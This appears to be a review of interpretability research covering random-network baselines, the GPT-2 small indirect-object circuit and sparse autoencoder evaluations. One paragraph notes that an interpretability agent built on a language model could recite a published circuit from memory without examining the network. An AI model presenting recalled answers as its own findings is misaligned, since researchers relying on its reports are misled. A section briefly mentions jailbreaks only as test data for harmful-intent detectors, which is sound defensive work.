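If 4 of 100 random copies match the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to reach significance at the usual 5% level only if none of them matches the trained network.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer. However, their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer, although they trended upwards in later layers. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Comparing these probes only with guessing would have greatly overstated what training contributed.

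The broader proposal covers cases where a random network is no help. Méloux and colleagues describe an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Researchers choose a range of questions $q$, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error $D$. The best explanation has the lowest average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right]$$

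If several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, the evidence does not identify one of them, and researchers should report the whole set.

One example is a tiny network in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the output on every input, so a circuit containing only A is as faithful as one containing only B. Preferring the smaller circuit or testing more inputs can't decide between them, because they are the same size and give the same outputs. Interventions can show where each circuit differs from the full network. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network under interventions on each node.

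In this example the researchers knew which interventions to try. Finding them in a large network is an open problem, so the proposal is easier to use for testing results than for reaching a unique explanation. Researchers can also choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. Méloux and colleagues accept this and ask only that researchers report their choice. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, but not researchers who care only whether an explanation is useful, because a benchmark of usefulness can also give false positives.

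Experiments that intervene on a network can also produce explanations of networks that have learned nothing. Causal abstraction methods match the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network and check the match by swapping activations. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find such matches in random networks. A good match is weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm when the method allows more flexible matching.

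### What a random network contains

The salmon had no information about the photographs, so any sign that it was responding to them had to be false. But a random network does receive its input, and it passes much of the information on. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the architecture of an image network is informative in itself. A network that starts from random weights and trains on a single picture can remove noise or fill in missing parts without any other training data. Heap and colleagues allow that an autoencoder trained on a random transformer may correctly describe the simple computation the transformer performs. A positive result on a random network can therefore be true, and it discredits a method only if the researcher's claim was about something the random network lacks.

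Méloux and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a small Pythia model. The probes explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed the names, because the trained word vectors carry geographical information. With random layers on top of those vectors, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layer. The model does contain geographical information, and the random layers' results do not count against that. But the only evidence in this test that the trained layers build a map of the world is their improvement over the random layers, which is far smaller than their improvement over guessing.

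The right null model removes the thing the researcher is claiming and keeps as much of the rest as possible.

| Claim | Suitable null model | If the null model does as well |
|---|---|---|
| One of many neurons responds to a concept | The same search with shuffled labels, keeping the best score each time | The neuron may be a chance find |
| The probe reads grammar and has not just memorised words | A fixed random label for each word | The score may come from word identity |
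| The probe detects more than position | Real labels shuffled within each position | Position may explain the score |
| Training produced the structure | The same architecture with random weights | Architecture and input are enough |
| The layers add to what the word vectors supply | Trained word vectors with random layers | The layers added nothing measurable |
| One layer's learned weights matter | Random weights in that layer only | The result does not depend on what that layer learned |
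| Individual neurons carry the concepts | A random rotation of the activations | Nothing is special about the neurons |
| These components carry out the behaviour | Random circuits of the same size | Many sets of components would do |

Some of these comparisons cannot test certain claims. Rotating the activations leaves an ordinary linear probe's accuracy essentially unchanged, because the probe can rotate its weights to match, so the rotation cannot test whether training produced the information. The method of randomisation also matters. Heap and colleagues' scrambled models, whose weights matched the trained ones in size, resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. A researcher who used only the untrained model might have attributed to learning a difference that came from the size of the weights.

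## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

A comparison with random networks can show that training added something to a model, but not what it added. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the most studied attempt to work this out for a language model. It explains how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is known as indirect object identification. The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each with an assigned role. Other researchers have since retested the circuit with different methods, and they disagree about what some of the results mean.

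Most of these tests use the same measure of success. Before a model converts its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, the raw scores are called logits, and

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences. Its average probability was only 49% because other words can also follow "to". Those words don't affect the logit difference, which compares only the two names.

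### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's activation and lets every later part of the network respond. Path patching sends the change only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from a head to the output, and holds the other heads at their original values. This separates heads that write the answer from heads that influence it through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

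A head "attends" to an earlier token when it gives that token a large weight and copies information from it. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads at the second "John" get the same information less directly, by attending to "went", which a previous token head has already marked as the word after "John". S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last word, "to", where they reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

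| Head type | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect the first "John" from the second |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition using the mark on "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
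| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are disabled |

The evidence for these roles varies. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They tested the S-inhibition heads by patching in activations from altered sentences, in which the repeated name was in the wrong position, was the wrong name, or both. The results roughly fit

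$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the right name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. Reversing only the position gives −1.32 by this formula, and the measured value was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The S-inhibition heads mainly transmit where the repeated name is, and only secondarily which name it is. The evidence about the duplicate token and induction heads is thinner. Wang and colleagues confirmed their attention patterns on random text but did not have time to check in detail what the heads write.

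When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They knocked out every attention head outside it by replacing the head's activation with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about grammar. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. A circuit is faithful if

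$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 3.10 of the original 3.56, or 87%.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out backup heads that the model would use if others failed. Completeness tests for this. For every set of heads $K$ within the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, which means that the circuit and the model should respond in the same way to the same damage.

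Minimality tests whether the circuit includes heads that it doesn't need. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is useful because removing one of several similar heads may have little effect while the others still work. Head 7.9 (head 9 in layer 7, counting from zero) is one of the four S-inhibition heads. With the other three removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.92. With head 7.9 removed as well, it fell to 0.24. The minimality score is therefore 0.68, or 19% of the full model's 3.56. Some backup heads barely pass. For head 9.0, the values were 0.45 and 0.41, a difference of about 1%.

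The circuit failed the hardest completeness test. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole head types from both the circuit and the model, the two stayed close. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference, so components outside the circuit make a large difference once those heads are gone. The sets they list contain four to seven heads of mixed types, and they could not explain why these combinations matter.

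"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit with half as many heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Many circuit studies lack this kind of evidence. However, Wang and colleagues admit that someone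 could have found the failure without the circuit, and they do not fully understand what the heads do on these sentences.

### How ablation choices change the score

The 87% depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues disabled the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable choices and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. If the score is above 100%, the circuit favors the right name by a larger margin than the full model does, so the components outside it must normally reduce that margin. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports a circuit, in a small Pythia model, whose logit difference was about three and a half times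 the full model's.

Researchers can test a circuit by ablating either whole heads or the connections between them. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the scores rose substantially. When they also limited ablation to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, which is troubling because this version best matches the original claim. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated every token position.

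The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Although the circuit matches the model on average, it doesn't on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

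Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is correct, because the method partly defines the task. They studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew exactly what each network computed. In one network, a connection carried only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that method. It doesn't count when the replacement is the activation from another input, because nothing changes. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network because they used activations from other inputs, while the reference circuit assumed replacement with zeros. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the reference circuit matched their ablation method.

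An average over sentences whose next word should be a name preserves the information that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between names, but not how it comes to output a name at all. The 87% figure therefore applies to one ablation method and does not measure the share of the mechanism that they found. This dependence on the ablation method is less damaging to their account of individual heads, which rests mostly on other experiments.

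### Patching a dormant pathway

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads transmit a position, but not exactly how the activations represent it. Because the repeated name is either first or second, a single direction could be enough. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for one with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. To patch from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, they calculated

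$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far each prompt's activation extends along $v$. The rest of $B$'s activation stays the same.

They found such a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not considered important. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the logit difference. But patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer.

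Makelov and colleagues explain this with a network that simply copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and calculates its output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two values, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third value would have given the same output, but this patch left that value unchanged. It picked up the difference between the inputs from the first value and passed it to the output through the second, a route the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues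 call this route a dormant pathway.

The same effect can arise in the MLP in GPT-2 small, because at least three quarters of its 3,072 activation dimensions cannot affect its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction, the direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They also argue that dormant pathways can explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where patching had not located them.

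The search worked much better on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to. Patching along one direction in it after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name movers cannot read, and patching the whole vector gave 123.6%. The direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. This is good evidence that the position signal travels where Wang and colleagues said it does.

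Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search method, rejected the label. They showed that the third value in the copying network would also count as an illusion under the same test, even though everyone agrees that it produces the output. Patching this value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but removing the disconnected part of that direction reduces the output to 1.8. They think directions like these are a real part of how a network represents information, and that a method should be able to discover them.

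Wu and colleagues also objected to measuring the effect of a patch by how much of the logit difference it removes. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failed search. The logit difference can fall by about half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components can contribute to the same task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the prediction.

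The two groups agree on most of the facts about GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, found a strong position signal in the residual stream at layer 8, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any. Their criticism of the test is fair, but it does not explain why patching the whole MLP leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two position signals that normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely.

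### Causal abstraction and its limits

Both groups tested whether part of a network plays the role of a variable in an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the value is "second", so the algorithm outputs the other name, "Mary". If a researcher replaces the value with "first", taken from another sentence, the algorithm outputs "John". The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, copying the corresponding activation from the other sentence, and checks whether the network also outputs "John". Interchange intervention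 accuracy is the percentage of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map $\phi$. They swap some of the transformed values and then reverse the transformation:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, which amount to rotating the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that no two inputs produce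 the same activations in any layer, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, if the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network, by calculating any variable from the activations and then choosing activations that produce the required output.

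Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned to identify indirect objects, yet complex maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

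This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem with probes, where a more powerful probe scores well by memorising.

Testing on new examples helps because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher can learn one that works on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complex map failed. Makelov and colleagues tested their residual-stream direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so their evidence is considerably stronger than a high score from an unrestricted map, though it still depends on the assumption that the model represents position linearly.

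### Several circuits for one behaviour

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1. These algorithms have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

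Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that reproduced the network's outputs, then interpreted the neurons in them. They found many perfect circuits, each of which could be interpreted in several ways. Next, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Each algorithm matched in several places with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Interventions could identify the right circuit in the earlier example of two redundant nodes, but here incompatible explanations passed the intervention tests too.

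Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so it constrains explanations much less than a language task does. The result proves that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but it does not show how many explanations fit GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation always needs to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that does so reliably may be enough. Someone who wants to know whether a model reached an answer honestly needs more, because two explanations can predict the same answer but describe different ways of reaching it.

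Another response is that different circuits may be different views of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits extracted from inputs in different frequency bands. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit from one band also worked on the others, its connections were not specifically necessary for its own band, and activations from different bands were interchangeable. The paper calls the apparent difference in how the model handles each band "phantom specialization". Comparing lists of connections can therefore exaggerate a disagreement, and researchers need to test whether the circuits behave differently.

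Different circuits can share a mechanism, but researchers have to show this in each case. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried 15,840 combinations of analysis settings for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold, and Mahale found that these circuits differed in function as well as in structure.

### What researchers still accept

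The best-supported part of Wang and colleagues' account is the last stage, in which S-inhibition heads transmit the position of the repeated name and name movers copy the other name. Path patching, the copying test, the altered sentences and the direction Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream all support it. Wu and colleagues reached similar conclusions by training directions on the outputs of individual heads and groups of heads. In layer 8, leaving out heads 6 and 10, which are S-inhibition heads, weakened the results most. In layer 9, the most important head was head 9, Wang and colleagues' strongest name mover. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, still uses these roles as its reference account of the task.

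The exact list of heads is less well supported. Wu and colleagues found that no head in layer 8 carried a usable position signal by itself. Heads 6 and 10 together matched the algorithm in less than 20% of swaps, compared with about 70% for the residual stream. In layer 9, it took up to 11 of the 12 heads to recover the correct name as well as the whole layer did. The computation seems more spread out than a list of 26 heads with separate jobs suggests.

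The role of the MLPs also remains open. Wang and colleagues left them all running when they tested the circuit. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of these later MLPs together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. It is also unclear how far the account extends beyond GPT-2 small. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found that some of the heads directly affecting the answer did not attend to either name.

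Researchers have begun to build AI agents that look for circuits automatically, and they can test an agent by comparing its findings with a published circuit. This circuit is now so well known that it is harder to use for such a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory, including its name movers, S-inhibition heads and several head numbers, and wrongly credits the original paper to Anthropic. An agent built on such a model could give the published answer without finding anything in the network.

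## Sparse autoencoder features and their usefulness on practical tasks

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for better units of explanation than single neurons or attention heads. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as combinations of thousands of learned "features", many of which people can recognise and name. Many interpretability researchers spent 2024 improving these autoencoders. Several groups then compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

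### From an activation to a named feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns from activations at one place in a language model. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $h$, one for each feature. Its decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

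$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active features at a time. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each. Each column of $W_D$ is a direction in the model's activations, so researchers can also use any feature to steer the model.

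Training a sparse autoencoder produces features without descriptions. In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model reads passages with the activating words marked and proposes a description. For a feature that is most active in passages about pitchers, home runs and the World Series, the description might be "baseball". A language model then receives the description and 14 other passages: two that activate the feature very strongly, two sampled in proportion to their activation, and ten chosen at random. The model predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a model that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 71%, so an average of 84% is only 13 percentage points higher.

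Steering tests whether the feature affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set a feature's activation to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = \hat{x}(h \text{ with } h_f = \alpha) + \big(x - \hat{x}(h)\big)$$

Adding the reconstruction error back means only feature $f$ changes. If a model told to "Write a poem" now writes about baseball, that is some causal evidence for the feature's name.

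Calling this feature "the baseball feature" could mean that it is active on text about baseball and little else, that raising it makes the model write about baseball, or that the model uses this direction to represent baseball. The description test addresses the first claim and steering addresses the second. The third needs evidence that later layers use the direction in ordinary operation. Even the first claim may hold only for some kinds of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites an experiment in which a "refusal" feature identified from chat data did not generalize to web text in the same model.

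### What the internal scores measure

Developers of autoencoders have mostly judged them by how well they reconstruct activations for a given number of active features. One measure is the variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Another is the loss recovered, which tests whether the language model still works when it receives $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$:

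$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal error in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its error with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its error with the activation set to zero. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0. The loss recovered is 7.6/8.0, or 95%, even though the model's error has risen by a fifth. The score is high partly because setting the activation to zero raises the error so much.

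Even an autoencoder that reconstructs activations perfectly may explain nothing about them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, with unlimited features, an autoencoder could in theory work like a lookup table, with a separate feature for each activation and only one active at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides a less extreme example, using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs it tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

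Heap and colleagues found high description scores on random networks. Another weakness of these scores is that they usually give every feature equal weight. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe an autoencoder in which most features each detect one specific pair of words, while the few remaining features carry all the information needed for reconstruction. The average description score would be excellent, even though nobody could interpret those few important features. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

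### Absorption, splitting and training seeds

The sparsity penalty can also distort features in a way that these scores miss. An autoencoder might learn one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Activating both on "snake" is redundant, because the word already determines its first letter. Training can reduce the penalty by building the first-letter information into the "snake" feature and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. Researchers call this absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that is active on 95% of words that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

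The description test is bad at finding these gaps. Its positive examples all come from passages where the feature is active, so a missed word appears only if it is among the ten random passages. A "harmful request" feature with the same kind of gap could score well and still fail to activate on some harmful requests. Karvonen and colleagues find absorption by training an ordinary probe for each first letter and looking for words that the probe classifies correctly but the main feature only partly covers, with other features covering the rest.

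Splitting occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small autoencoder has several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that a classifier for words beginning with L performed much better with two features than with one, while a classifier for N barely changed. The paper also found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality at once. Greater width also generally improved the loss recovered and the description scores. A developer who relied on those two measures would therefore choose wider autoencoders and, with most designs, get more absorption.

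Two autoencoders can also learn different features when they differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

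Later work makes the instability of features across training runs less alarming. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In artificial data, different runs found the same small subspace but divided it into features differently, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. In such cases, the evidence identifies the subspace but not the individual features. Researchers who base a claim on one named feature can check whether it reappears under other seeds.

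### Detecting harmful requests

If autoencoder features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should rely less on accidental patterns in its training data. Smith and colleagues tested this prediction in 2025 by training classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for testing on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar examples came from different sources and used different jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some were harmless tasks that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

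An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A classifier with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

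Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, its score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only familiar prompts would have hidden most of this loss. Smith and colleagues don't know how much of the remaining gap the autoencoders caused. "Harmful intent" may be a loose category that the model doesn't represent as one concept, although the linear probe's success makes that explanation less convincing.

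The autoencoder did help the team find problems in the training data. One of the features that best separated the original training sets responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, and this also helped the linear probe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested autoencoders on a wide range of classification tasks. They sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. Simpler methods could also find flaws in the datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

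One comparison helps explain why studies disagree. Anthropic researchers reported that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting biological misuse when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. A linear probe that reads only the last token is at a disadvantage in that comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes combine information from the whole prompt, the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against explaining every disagreement this way, because the studies also used different features and classifiers.

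*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets and again found no advantage for autoencoder features over raw activations. Probes on raw activations averaged 92.21% accuracy. The paper also tested a slower method that calculates the best sparse combination of features separately for each activation. This method beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and the raw-activation probe on six, by an average of 0.2 points. Better ways of finding sparse features could therefore remove the disadvantage, but a gain of 0.2 points would rarely justify the extra work.

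### Steering and AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, which they sampled from the published descriptions of autoencoder features for two Gemma 2 models. For the detection test, each method had to recognise text containing the concept, including difficult negative examples in which a related word had a different meaning. For the steering test, each method had to make the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each response a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall mark was the harmonic mean,

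$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any of the three marks is zero. A model that ignores the instruction and repeats "baseball" therefore gets no credit.

Difference in means is the simplest steering method that uses activations. It averages the activations for text with a concept, subtracts the average for text without it, and uses the result as the steering direction. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds a small number of weights to a model.

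| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

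Most of the autoencoders' shortfall on detection came from choosing the wrong feature. Using labelled examples to choose features raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that useful features existed but the published descriptions did not identify them. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result. However, counting words scored 0.914, so a high score on this test does not show much understanding of the concepts.

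Better detection did not lead to better steering. The linear probe was one of the worst steering methods despite being among the best detectors, and using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features slightly lowered those features' steering score.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly reversed the steering result in 2026. They matched features to topics using the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After applying a filter that favoured features likely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but overall they still did worse than prompting. Removing the filter made little difference, so features that closely matched a topic also tended to affect the output.

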